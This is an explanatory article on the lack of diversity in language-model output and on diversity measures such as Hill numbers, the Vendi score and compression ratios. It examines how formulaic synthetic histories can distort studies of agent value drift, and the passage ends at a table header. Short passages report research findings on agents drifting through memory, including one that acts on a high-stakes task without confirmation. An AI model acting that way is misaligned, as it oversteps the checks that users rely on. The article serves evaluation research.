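# Lack of diversity in text generated by language models, and what it does to studies of value drift

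## What it means for generated text to lack diversity

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use these programs to write stories, survey answers, training data and, increasingly, invented pasts for other AI systems. Generated text lacks diversity when its pieces resemble one another more than comparable pieces written by people do, for example by repeating the same idea, plot or closing sentence. This is a particular problem for research on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools and often keep a memory of earlier work. Researchers who want to know whether an agent's values change over months of experience can rarely wait that long, so they have a model write the experience instead. If the writing lacks diversity, they may mistake the effect of the writing for the effect of the experience.

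### How a model draws text

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, describes the model as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token and a finished text is a path from the root to a leaf. Two runs from the same prompt diverge at the first draw that differs. How often runs diverge depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability and on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw.

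Diversity is therefore a property of the whole tree, and a single text gives hardly any evidence about it. A work diary that opens with a late delivery and ends with a resolution to phone the supplier sooner is fine on its own. The lack of diversity becomes apparent only when the next nineteen diaries open and end the same way.

Developers first train a base model, which only continues text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the character that chatbots present, notes that this early training makes a model able to play many characters. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, and may include fine-tuning on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human judgments and training against a written specification. Much of the variety disappears during post-training, though *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that two models with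 the same three training stages lost variety at different stages.

### Alike compared with what

Generated text is too uniform only relative to the people or sources it is meant to represent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) accordingly defines mode collapse as occurring when two texts from the model match, or nearly match, more often than two texts from those people or sources.

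Generated text can also be more varied than human text. Skobelev and colleagues compared the answers of four small instruction-following models to three large social surveys with those of the human respondents. For three of the models, two answers to the same question matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often, at the median, as two people's answers did. On programming problems, the ratios for the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote programs that were more varied than the human solutions, which the researchers call over-dispersion. All four models were far smaller than those that now write long agent histories, and survey answers are short, so the numbers do not carry over to those histories. They do show that generated text is not always less varied than human text, and that the difference depends on the model and the task.

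*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) points out that some tasks call for similar responses, and favours asking whether two responses differ in a way that matters to the user. For example, twenty diaries from one office should use the same date format, but they should not describe the same crisis.

### Four questions about sameness

Complaints that model text is uniform combine at least four separate questions, and the answer to one can be good while the answer to another is bad.

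Generated text can lack diversity because one model gives similar responses each time it gets the same prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. It compared responses by embedding similarity, in which another model turns each text into a list of numbers and the closeness of the lists stands for closeness of meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity within a set of 50 was above 0.8, while unrelated responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some similarity is expected because answers to one prompt share a topic and usually a format, whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that among pairs of responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. It still found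 more similarity in the original data than this explains, with roughly two to three times as many pairs above 0.8.

Different models can produce the same imagery. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 604 of the 750 responses (80.5%) compared time to a river. Since no model contributed more than 50 responses, at least 13 of the 15 must have used the river. Jiang and colleagues had described their own, similar collection as two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this and see one dominant image with a long tail of rarer ones, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. They also found that time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the river is an extreme case. Models do differ on other features. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes each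 model as having its own favourite phrases and names, such as *Elara* for Google's Gemma and *Elias* for some others. Mixing several generators may therefore vary the characters' names without varying the story's ideas.

A corpus usually comes from many prompts, which add variety of their own, so it can look diverse even when the responses to each prompt are nearly identical. Suppose twenty prompts each ask for the diary of someone with a different job. The diaries will mention ladders, invoices and blood pressure, and a count of distinct words will look high, even if every prompt would yield nearly the same diary on a second run. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) observes that researchers commonly judge a model's diversity by sampling over a wide range of prompts, and that the result gives little idea of how the model treats any one topic.

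Text can also be diverse in one respect and repetitive in another. Rios-Sialer notes that a broad vocabulary can still convey one meaning. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) simulated about 4,000 conversations between invented people and found that the conversations often varied in content but were repetitive in style.

Comparing texts with one another will not show whether a single long text is too tidy. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generated 15 months of activity for each of ten imaginary users, about 1,770 logged events per user, or some four a day. Every change in a user's life had to have an explicit cause, such as a season or a major event, and leave evidence in at least one chain of events. A model then looked for faults and repaired them, including temporary habits that a user had never dropped. These rules suit a memory test,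 which needs right answers, but real people do keep up temporary habits, and they start new ones for no reason they could name. The ten histories could therefore differ from one another in every detail and still each be tidier than any real one.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

Model collapse is a different process from mode collapse, despite the similar name. It happens over several generations of models, when developers train each model on the output of the one before and rare content gradually disappears. Mode collapse can occur in a single model on a single prompt. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically, in a simplified case, that variation shrinks to nothing if each generation learns only from the output of the last. Keeping the original real data in the training data prevents this, but selecting generated samples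 for their closeness to a narrow reference brings the collapse back. In language, the losses can be small and specific. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) recalls translation experiments in which the French feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared altogether. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers and counts eight definitions of model collapse, one of which other researchers call mode collapse.

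### Why agents get invented pasts

Agents with memory now serve people over weeks or months, and what they have stored can change what they do later. Researchers who want to study this effect have to use generated records, because privacy keeps real records of long use out of reach, as Xie and colleagues explain. A synthetic history is a record of past conversations, tasks or notes that a model has written and that a researcher gives to an agent as if it were the agent's own.

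Besides speed and privacy, generated histories let a researcher write the same past twice, once with a certain experience and once without, which no archive allows. The drawback is lack of diversity, which some builders of such histories admit. *DolphinBench* (2026), a test of agent memory built around three invented office workers, warns that its generated conversations may lack the variety of writing styles, languages and habits of interaction found in real ones.

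Value drift is a lasting change in the values an agent expresses or acts on, measured against the agent's own starting point. Atif and colleagues gave about 1,200 simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey, a large international poll, and let them talk to one another repeatedly. Around half failed to express their assigned values within the first two conversations, and only 2% to 7% drifted afterwards. Comparing the agents' final behaviour with their assigned profiles would have greatly overstated drift, because most of the difference was there from the start.

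*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decay of an agent's stored knowledge, for example through repeated summarizing, from a shift in its goals. An agent that has garbled a client's address in its memory may still have the same values as before.

### Reading a history and training on one

One way a history can reach an agent is as text that the model reads when it answers, either in full or in parts retrieved by a memory system. This doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but *Agent Drift* (2026) stresses that behaviour can still shift. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up. The agent remembers the request and later acts on a high-stakes task without checking.

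Developers can also train the agent on the text, which changes its parameters. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a generator follows a written list of principles to write short first-person reflections on ordinary documents. The researchers insert these reflections into the documents and train a new model on the result, so that the intended character forms early.

Whether an agent only reads its history or is trained on it determines what an experiment can check. If the agent only reads it, the researcher can remove the history and ask the same question again, and the original behaviour returns because the model hasn't changed. A trained agent's history can't be removed this way, so the researcher needs a second agent, trained on something else, for comparison. Narrow text would presumably also affect the two kinds of agent differently. An agent that reads twenty copies of a phrase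 at once may treat them as a pattern to continue, whereas in training each copy moves the parameters a little further in the same direction.

### Twenty diaries with a lesson at the end

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent becomes careless after months in an office where skipping checks did no harm. A generator writes twenty work diaries, and in each one the agent skips a check and nothing goes wrong. The generator also ends every diary with a lesson learned, usually some version of "take more care next time", though nobody asked for one.

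After the agent reads the diaries, the researcher counts how often it checks its work on new tasks. The uneventful shortcuts may make the agent more careless, while the twenty lessons make it more careful. If the two effects roughly cancel, the count doesn't change and the researcher reports that the agent's values are stable. Many real diaries would stop at the end of the day without a lesson, so reading them might have changed the count.

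The same habit could also make an agent's values appear to change when they haven't. If the skipped checks were removed, the entries would describe twenty ordinary days, still with their lessons. After so many entries that end on a moral, the agent may end its written answers the same way. Its conscientiousness score would then rise, though it may have picked up only a way of ending a paragraph.

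Something like this second error has already occurred with real text. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, as the company approached its collapse. Unsafe responses accumulated over time, even for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

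A comparison group is the obvious safeguard. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the harm done by biased memories and subtracts the harm done by neutral ones. In the diary study, a neutral-history control group would read diaries of the same style and length without the skipped checks. If both groups read the same lessons, and the effect of the lessons simply adds to the effect of the skipped checks, subtraction removes the effect of the lessons. Subtraction fails if the lessons make both groups check everything, because there is then no difference to measure. It also fails if the generator matches each lesson to the day's events, so that diaries about skipped checks end with advice on checking and neutral ones end with advice on something else.

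An experiment is needed to tell whether formulaic writing affects an agent this much. The direct test would give two groups of agents the same events in the same order. One group would get them in twenty diaries written to the same formula, and the other in twenty that differ the way people's diaries do. The test would then compare the measured change in values between the two groups.

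## Measuring how varied a body of text is

To compare agents that read formulaic diaries with agents that read varied ones, a researcher needs to measure how varied each set of diaries is. There are dozens of measures, and two of them can rank the same pair of sets in opposite orders, because some count words, some compare meanings and some count themes. The same name can also refer to different formulas, so a diversity score is very hard to interpret without its formula. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 measures that use embeddings alone, and found that "Remote-Clique" means the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their average in another.

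### Counting themes

Suppose a reader sorts the twenty generated diaries by theme. Sixteen are about a late delivery, two about a quarrel with a colleague and two about a broken printer, so the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Twenty diaries by real office workers are split evenly across four themes.

Shannon entropy expresses how hard it is to guess the theme of a diary picked at random:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

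Here pᵢ is the share of theme i. The entropy is 0.64 for the generated diaries and 1.39 for the human ones, but few people have a feel for these units. Ecologists measuring the variety of species in a habitat take the exponential of the entropy, as *The Vendi Score* (2022) explains. This gives an effective number of themes, which is about 1.9 for the generated diaries and 4 for the human ones. The generated diaries are therefore as varied as a set with about 1.9 equally common themes.

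Another route to an effective number starts from the chance that two diaries drawn at random share a theme, which Skobelev and colleagues call the collision probability:

C = Σ pᵢ²

For the generated diaries this is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, and for the human ones 0.25. Dividing 1 by C gives the inverse Simpson index, which is about 1.5 for the generated set and again 4 for the human set. The collision ratio R divides the generated figure by the human one:

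R = C(generated) / C(human) = 0.66 / 0.25 = 2.64

Two generated diaries share a theme 2.64 times as often as two human diaries do. A ratio of 1 would mean the generated diaries were as varied as the human ones, and a ratio below 1 would mean they were too varied.

The two effective numbers, 1.9 and 1.5, differ because they give different weight to rare themes. Both belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers:

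D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0 the formula counts the themes, however rare they are. As q approaches 1 it becomes the exponential of entropy, and at q = 2 it is the inverse Simpson index. Suppose that in a much larger set, the broken printer, which had 10% of the diaries, is replaced by ten unusual themes with 1% each. The count of themes rises from 3 to 12 and the entropy-based number from 1.9 to 2.4, but the inverse Simpson index rises only from 1.52 to 1.54. The collision ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether a generator has kept the unusual days that real records contain.

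When the shares come from only twenty diaries, squaring them overstates how often two diaries share a theme, because it counts each diary as matching itself. Counting only pairs of different diaries corrects this. Of the 190 such pairs in each set, 122 generated pairs and 40 human pairs share a theme, so the ratio is 3.05 instead of 2.64. The correction is unnecessary if the shares describe what the generator would write in the long run.

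The collision ratio also depends on how the reader defines the themes. If the reader had filed everything under "a problem at work", both sets would have had one theme and the ratio would have been 1. A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that the generator chose the right themes. A generator that wrote equally often about fires, lottery wins, lawsuits and ghosts would still have a ratio of 1 when compared with the human diaries.

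Skobelev and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require themes. It replaces the yes-or-no match with any similarity score between 0 and 1, averaged over pairs of texts from the same prompt. The generated and human texts must be scored with the same similarity function, or the ratio is meaningless.

### Counting words and phrases

The oldest measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words V divided by the total number of words N. It has a serious flaw, which follows from the way vocabulary grows. According to Heaps' law, an empirical rule that fits most long texts fairly well,

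V = K × N^β

where K and β are constants for a given kind of text, and β for English is often around 0.5. With K = 40 and β = 0.5, a text of 10,000 words contains 4,000 different words and a text of 40,000 words contains 8,000. The type-token ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.2, though nothing about the writing has changed.

The growth curve can be more useful than the ratio. When a researcher joins twenty diaries end to end, the vocabulary stops growing after the first if the diaries are identical, and keeps growing if later ones add new words. Those words may only be names and job terms. The curve also depends on the order of the texts, so the researcher should shuffle them several times. The researcher should also fit β over the same range of N for both sets.

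MTLD, the "measure of textual lexical diversity", largely avoids the length problem. It runs through a text word by word until the type-token ratio drops to a fixed threshold, usually 0.72, then starts again from the next word. The score is the average length of these stretches, so a higher score means a more varied vocabulary. MTLD is unstable for very short texts, and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves it undefined below 50 words.

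MTLD and the moving-average type-token ratio both measure variety within a single text. The latter averages the type-token ratio over a fixed-size window that slides along the text. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) reports a higher moving average for 120 model-written texts than for 240 human ones (43.0 against 38.5), even though the model-written texts were much longer (466 words against 273). The models used a wider vocabulary within each text, but the 120 texts could still all be alike, since twenty copies of one richly worded diary have the same average MTLD as the original.

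Distinct-n does compare texts with one another. It pools them and divides the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) by the total number of n-grams. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applies it to ten outputs per prompt, and adds a version meant to correct for length:

adjusted distinct-n = U / (W × (1 − ((W − 1)/W)^M))

U is the number of different n-grams found, M is the total number, and W is the number of possible n-grams, which is the vocabulary size to the power n. The denominator is the number of different n-grams that M random draws would produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a text of 10,000 words, random draws would give about 9,060 different single words, so the denominator corrects somewhat for length. But there are 2.5 billion possible word pairs, and random draws would almost never repeat one, so for pairs the denominator is close to M and corrects very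 little. The adjusted score for pairs therefore falls with length just as the unadjusted score does.

Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many word sequences, up to four words long, a text shares with one or more reference texts. To get self-BLEU, a researcher scores each text against all the others and takes the average:

self-BLEU = (1/n) Σ BLEU(yᵢ, all other texts)

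A high self-BLEU score means that the texts reuse each other's phrases. Paraphrase lowers the score, so twenty retellings of one day in different words look varied. Texts on different subjects share so few phrases that the score is close to zero. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared summaries of 500 news articles and found a self-BLEU of 0.001 for GPT-4 and 0 for the journalists. Self-BLEU is also slow to compute. The same paper estimated that it and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

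Self-repetition is better suited to stock phrases. For each four-word sequence in a text, the researcher counts how many other texts contain it, adds up the counts, and takes a logarithm:

self-repetition = log(Σ Nᵢ + 1)

The score for the set is the average over all texts. If all twenty diaries end with "take more care next time", that phrase alone contains two four-word sequences, each found in 19 other diaries. The sum for each diary is then 38, and the score, using natural logarithms, is about 3.7. If the generator rewords the lesson each time, the score drops to zero even though all the diaries still end with the same lesson.

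Compression offers a quick summary of all such repetition. A program like gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones, so repetitive text shrinks more:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that this ratio closely tracks most of the slower word-overlap scores. With length controlled, it was 2.4 for the instructions in Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers, and 6.0 for Unnatural Instructions, which a language model wrote with almost no human labour. A higher ratio here means more redundancy, but *SPA* (2026) takes a lower ratio to mean more redundancy, so anyone quoting the figure should say whether the original or compressed size is the numerator. Gzip also searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,500 words of English, and will miss a phrase that recurs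 at longer intervals. A compressor with a larger window is safer for long histories.

Replacing each word with its part of speech before compressing a text reveals repeated sentence patterns, because "the driver apologized" and "a customer complained" become the same string. In the news comparison, this version of the compression ratio separated human-written from model-written summaries more often than any other score.

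### Comparing meanings

The usual measure of variety in meaning is the mean pairwise distance between embeddings:

mean distance = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ dᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of texts, and dᵢⱼ is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity. Two sets of texts can have the same mean distance even if one contains far fewer distinct texts. For example, ten copies of one diary and ten copies of another, with a distance of 1 between the two diaries, have a mean distance of 0.53. Twenty different diaries, each at a distance of 0.53 from every other, have the same mean.

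The Vendi score tells these sets apart. It is an effective number like the ones above, but it works from similarities and needs no themes. The researcher puts the similarity of every pair in an n × n table K, with 1 on the diagonal, divides the table by n, and finds its eigenvalues λᵢ. These are non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and they play the part of theme shares:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

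For two texts with similarity 0.9, the eigenvalues are (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 and (1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.05, which give a score of about 1.22. Two identical texts score 1 and two unrelated ones score 2. In the twenty-diary example, the set with two repeated diaries scores 2.0 and the set in which all differ scores 8.7. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the idea to the other Hill numbers, so a researcher can again choose how much the rare kinds count.

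The Vendi score depends heavily on the embedding model. Twenty diaries score 1.8 under a model that gives every pair a similarity of 0.9, and 2.8 under one that gives every pair 0.8. The score also can't exceed the number of texts, so the two sets being compared should be the same size.

Su and colleagues tested how well such measures rank sets of text whose variety is known. They built series of five sets, each with 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, and changed one thing at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. No measure responded to only one of these. Graph Entropy, which treats the texts as a network, came closest to the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, against 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance did much worse on the Wikipedia text than on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise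 against using it. That advice is based mainly on results from one embedding model, and mean distance did reasonably well with another. All the tests used single sentences, so it is unclear how well the measures rank documents as long as a work diary.

Su and colleagues also tried the Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour. It scored 0.82 and is easy to understand. A value near zero means that almost every text has a near-duplicate, as in the set with two repeated diaries.

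Embeddings mostly register what a text is about, and they often put two opposite opinions on one subject close together. A natural language inference (NLI) model is more useful here. Given two texts, it labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. A simple diversity score is then

NLI diversity = (contradictions − entailments) / number of pairs

and runs from −1 to 1. This matters for studies of values. Ten diaries that treat a skipped check as sensible and ten that treat it as reckless share a topic, but a good NLI model would find contradictions between them. The score has an obvious weakness as a general measure, because most diaries about different days neither contradict nor entail each other. A set with twenty unrelated events scores about 0, while two nearly identical diaries that disagree on whether the parcel arrived score 1.

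### What readers judge to be similar

These formulas are all substitutes for human judgment, and Qiu and colleagues checked how well some of them match it. They took 90 pairs of model responses to open-ended requests and edited some of the responses to vary their layout. Eight annotators rated the pairs from 1 to 5, with three annotators per pair, first for overall similarity and a day later for similarity in meaning and in form separately. Form covered layout, sentence construction and tone.

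Meaning mattered more than form to the overall ratings. Its correlation with them was 0.714 when form was held constant, while the correlation for form was 0.326 when meaning was held constant. Embedding similarity between whole responses correlated at 0.417 with the ratings for meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence raised this to 0.606. This method finds each sentence's closest counterpart in the other response, averages these similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages. BLEU, which measures only shared wording, also did better than whole-response embeddings, at 0.538.

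The advantage of sentence matching over embeddings is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.462 to 0.722 for sentence matching and from 0.220 to 0.586 for embeddings. The annotators also agreed much less about meaning (0.329) than about form (0.606), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement limits how closely any measure can match their judgments of meaning.

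The result is clearer for form, where embedding similarity correlated with the ratings at only 0.140, which is not distinguishable from zero. Whether both responses used lists correlated with those ratings at 0.590. In one pair, two explanations of a "linear graph" had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but they defined the term in incompatible ways, and the annotators rated their similarity 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form. Anyone who checks twenty diaries with embeddings alone could therefore miss that they all have the same layout.

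### Similarity within a model and between models

Qiu and colleagues went on to compare 18 models with 25 measures, which cover meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. They started from 300 open-ended requests and removed instructions about style or format. After filtering out bad responses they kept the 279 requests for which every model had at least 30 valid ones. For each measure they calculated three average distances: between responses from the same model, between responses from different models, and between random pairs from the whole collection. The first two use responses to the same request. They then combined the three:

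N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

N is 1 when another model's response is as close as a second response from the same model, and 0 when it is no closer than a random response. For embedding similarity, the distances were 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, so N is 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.905, the highest of the 25 measures. For BLEU, N was 0.341, so the models shared far less wording than meaning. N was lowest, at 0.101, for closing templates, which measure whether a response ends with a stock phrase such as an offer of further help. Each model was fairly consistent about such endings, but the models differed from one another.

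N is easy to misread because it would be 1 whether all the models drew from the same wide range of ideas or all repeated the same sentence with the same small variations. Its calculation also includes no human text, so N can't show that models are too uniform. Qiu and colleagues use N to rank the measures, and they report the raw distances beside it.

The comparison over time uses only the raw distances. Fifteen of the models came from five families, with one release from each family in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance within a model changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them. The distance between models changed on 21 and rose on 14. On most of the measures that changed, then, texts from the same model became more alike, while texts from different models became less alike. The average embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, but the distance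 by sentence matching rose by 9.6%, so whether models appear to be converging depends on the measure. The largest increase in distance, 169%, was for the use of closing templates, while models became more alike in whether they use lists.

These were mostly small open models of different sizes, so the trend can't be attributed to any one cause. Separately, Qiu and colleagues followed two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through the stages of post-training. Many differences in layout and stock phrases became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization then brought the models' outputs closer in meaning (the embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 to 0.172) but widened some differences in form.

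The fall in distance between texts from the same model is the more troubling of the two findings for someone writing synthetic histories, because a newer generator may produce diaries that are better written but more similar to one another.

### Length, topic and incoherent text

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out that post-training tends to make responses longer, and that n-gram scores fall with length. A model can therefore look more repetitive just because it writes more. The news comparison in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* shows how length can distort scores. The journalists' original articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62, while GPT-4's summaries averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.36. The lower ratio made the summaries seem more varied. When all the texts were the same length, the order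 reversed, with the articles at 2.27 and GPT-4's summaries at 2.29.

The simplest way to deal with differences in length is to cut texts to a common length. *SPA*, for instance, drops texts under 100 words and keeps the first 100 words of the rest. This would work badly for the twenty diaries, because it would remove the lessons at the end. A researcher could instead take excerpts of equal length from the beginning, middle and end. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) keeps the texts whole and corrects the score. It sorts texts of the same length into ten bands, from least to most varied, and reports how far a text moves up or down the bands. This needs a large collection of texts at every length, which few people have for work diaries.

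Topic can distort a score in either direction. A shared prompt makes responses more similar, and pooling many prompts makes them less similar. The first effect is the issue in the *Artificial Hivemind* dispute. As an example of the second, if a generator writes diaries for twenty jobs and has exactly one theme for each job, the pooled diaries have an effective number of 20, even though the diaries for any single job have an effective number of 1. The remedy is to calculate the score for each prompt and average the results, and to do the same for human texts on the same subjects.

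Incoherent text makes a body of text look more diverse than it is, because a garbled diary resembles no other and so lowers the similarity scores. Qiu and colleagues had a model discard responses that were off the subject, unfinished or full of stray technical text. This removed less than 4% of the output of most post-trained models but up to 24% for a base model. If 24% of texts are garbled and match nothing, two texts drawn at random are both coherent only 58% of the time. The collision probability is then 58% of what it would be for the coherent texts alone, and the effective number comes out 1.7 times too high.

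Filtering is a particular problem for synthetic histories. Real diaries sometimes break off mid-sentence, and a filter that discards unfinished text removes the kind of entry that generated histories already tend to lack. The researcher should run the same filter over the human diaries and report how much it removed from each set. The filter is too strict if it rejects many of the human diaries.

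### A set of measures to report together

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends compression ratios, self-repetition and self-BLEU, because they overlap little with one another. All of these concern form, and wording can become more varied while meaning narrows, so a set of histories needs measures of meaning as well. A reasonable report would give the following for the generated texts and for comparable human ones, prompt by prompt and with equal numbers of texts:

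- the collision ratio for themes that a reader has labelled, with the number of themes found in each set, since the ratio is insensitive to rare ones
- the Vendi score, with the name of the embedding model, or the average similarity by sentence matching if the texts are long
- the compression ratio for words and for parts of speech, on excerpts of equal length
- self-repetition of four-word sequences, on the same excerpts
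- the share of texts with each habit that a reader has noticed, such as a list, a heading or a lesson at the end
- the average length of the texts and the share that the filter removed.

Self-BLEU is worth adding when the set is small enough to compare every pair, and NLI diversity when the histories are supposed to contain conflicting views. Counting habits is the crudest measure on the list, but it is the one that would have revealed the problem with the twenty diaries. A reader counting the endings would find that all twenty close with a lesson. A lesson reworded each time barely raises the self-repetition score, and an embedding of a whole diary may hardly reflect one closing sentence.

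## Choosing what to compare generated text with

A similarity of 0.8 between two work diaries could mean that the generator repeats itself, or only that both texts are work diaries. To find out, a researcher needs a baseline, the same score calculated for texts that show how much similarity to expect without such repetition. Much of the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* is about which baseline to use.

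### The measurements behind the hivemind claim

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They kept short, harmless requests in English and had GPT-4o sort them. It classed 26,070 as open-ended, meaning that several answers would be equally valid. These requests make up the Infinity-Chat dataset. Three human raters then judged each of 100 requests from the dataset. For 89 of the 100, a majority of raters agreed that the request was open-ended, but in 19% of cases raters thought there were fewer than three reasonable answers.

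The requests differ greatly in how much their answers can vary. One asks for a metaphor involving time, which allows many different answers. Another asks for a paraphrase of a single sentence about whether a web domain is in scope, and two competent paraphrases will be nearly identical, whoever writes them.

The experiments covered more than 70 models, 25 of which appear in the main results. The main runs used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.9, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Discarding the less likely tokens probably removed some variety by itself.

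To compare models, the team pooled the 1,250 responses that 25 models gave to a request, picked out the 50 most similar, and counted how many models they came from. The average was about 8. If each model's responses had resembled only one another, all 50 would have come from one model. The team also reworded 30 of the requests in four ways each. Average similarity was 0.821 among responses to the same wording and 0.781 across wordings, so changing the wording made little difference. The claim that metaphors about time form two clusters, rivers and weavers, came from plotting them in two dimensions.

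### One river and no second cluster

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor experiment with mostly newer models. They point out that a two-dimensional plot keeps only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic, so very different metaphors can appear close together. They therefore had a language model read each metaphor about time and list what the metaphor compared time to.

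The river appeared in about 80% of responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because 132 responses offered several metaphors. Those responses all came from five of the models, and 26 of the 37 images appeared only in those responses. Among the 617 responses that used one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number of images was 1.9, compared with 6.2 across all responses. The 1.9 comes from one dominant image and a few rare ones, but two equally common images would give almost the same number, so anyone who reports an effective number should also give the largest share.

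Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 of their own responses, from 43 models. The river appeared in 90.2% of these, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Weaving is hard to call a main cluster at that rate, and the original data were, if anything, more concentrated than the phrase "two clusters" implies. However, these responses do not test the published plot directly, because the plot covers a different set of models, 25 in all, and some coarse clustering settings did find two groups.

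Jiang and colleagues published a revised version in October 2026, after the critique. They still describe a secondary cluster around the weaver, but they acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple and that embeddings may miss some of the variation.

Measured diversity also depends on the topic. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the main idea of 100 responses per topic. The most common idea accounted for 72% of the metaphors about change but only 23% of those about nature. A test on one topic could therefore make the same models look very repetitive or fairly varied.

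### How similar two different ideas already are

The more important disagreement is about the threshold of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity scores of responses to the same request with those of responses to different requests. Only one pair in 2,000 from different requests scores above 0.8, so a model whose responses to the same request routinely score that high looks extraordinary. But the texts in the baseline pairs are on unrelated subjects, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air, so any writer who answers one request several times and stays on the subject will score higher than the baseline.

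Schaeffer and colleagues built their stricter baseline from pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways. When they clustered the embeddings of responses to 50 requests, the pairs had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% were above 0.8. When they had a model label the main idea of each response to 15 requests, the median was 0.70, and 20% were above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-request pairs were above 0.8 in a run meant to increase variety, and at least as many were under the ordinary settings. The 61.2% figure is 1.9 times the first baseline percentage and 3.1 times the second, which is the surplus of "two to three times" that remains after the critique.

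A rough calculation shows what this surplus implies. Suppose that every pair with the same idea scores above 0.8, and that 20% of the other pairs do too. If s is the share of pairs with the same idea, then

s + 0.20 × (1 − s) = 0.612

and s is about 0.52. With 32% in place of 20%, it is 0.43. The share must be higher if some same-idea pairs score below 0.8. So about half of the pairs, or more, repeated an idea, although the rates come from different sets of requests and the result is only approximate.

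Whether half is too many depends on how often people would repeat an idea. Most people asked to complete "as busy as a" would write "bee". Human answers would also score higher than a baseline made up only of different ideas, because any collection in which ideas sometimes recur will do so.

The count of 8 models among the 50 most similar responses has the same problem. If the 25 models were interchangeable, 50 responses drawn at random from the 1,250 would include about 21.9 models on average (25 × 0.875), since the draw would miss any given model with a probability of about 0.125. If the models had nothing in common, the expected count would be 1. The observed count of 8 is between these two figures, but 21.9 is only a guide because the 50 most similar responses are not a random draw. Neither team measured the count for 25 human writers.

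The findings that models concentrate heavily on one image for time and repeat themselves more than a shared prompt explains therefore still hold. The finding of two clusters and the comparison with unrelated text do not hold up. Neither side's evidence settles whether the models are less varied than people.

### Four baselines, from weakest to strongest

| Baseline | What it shows if the generated text is more uniform | What it leaves open |
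|---|---|---|
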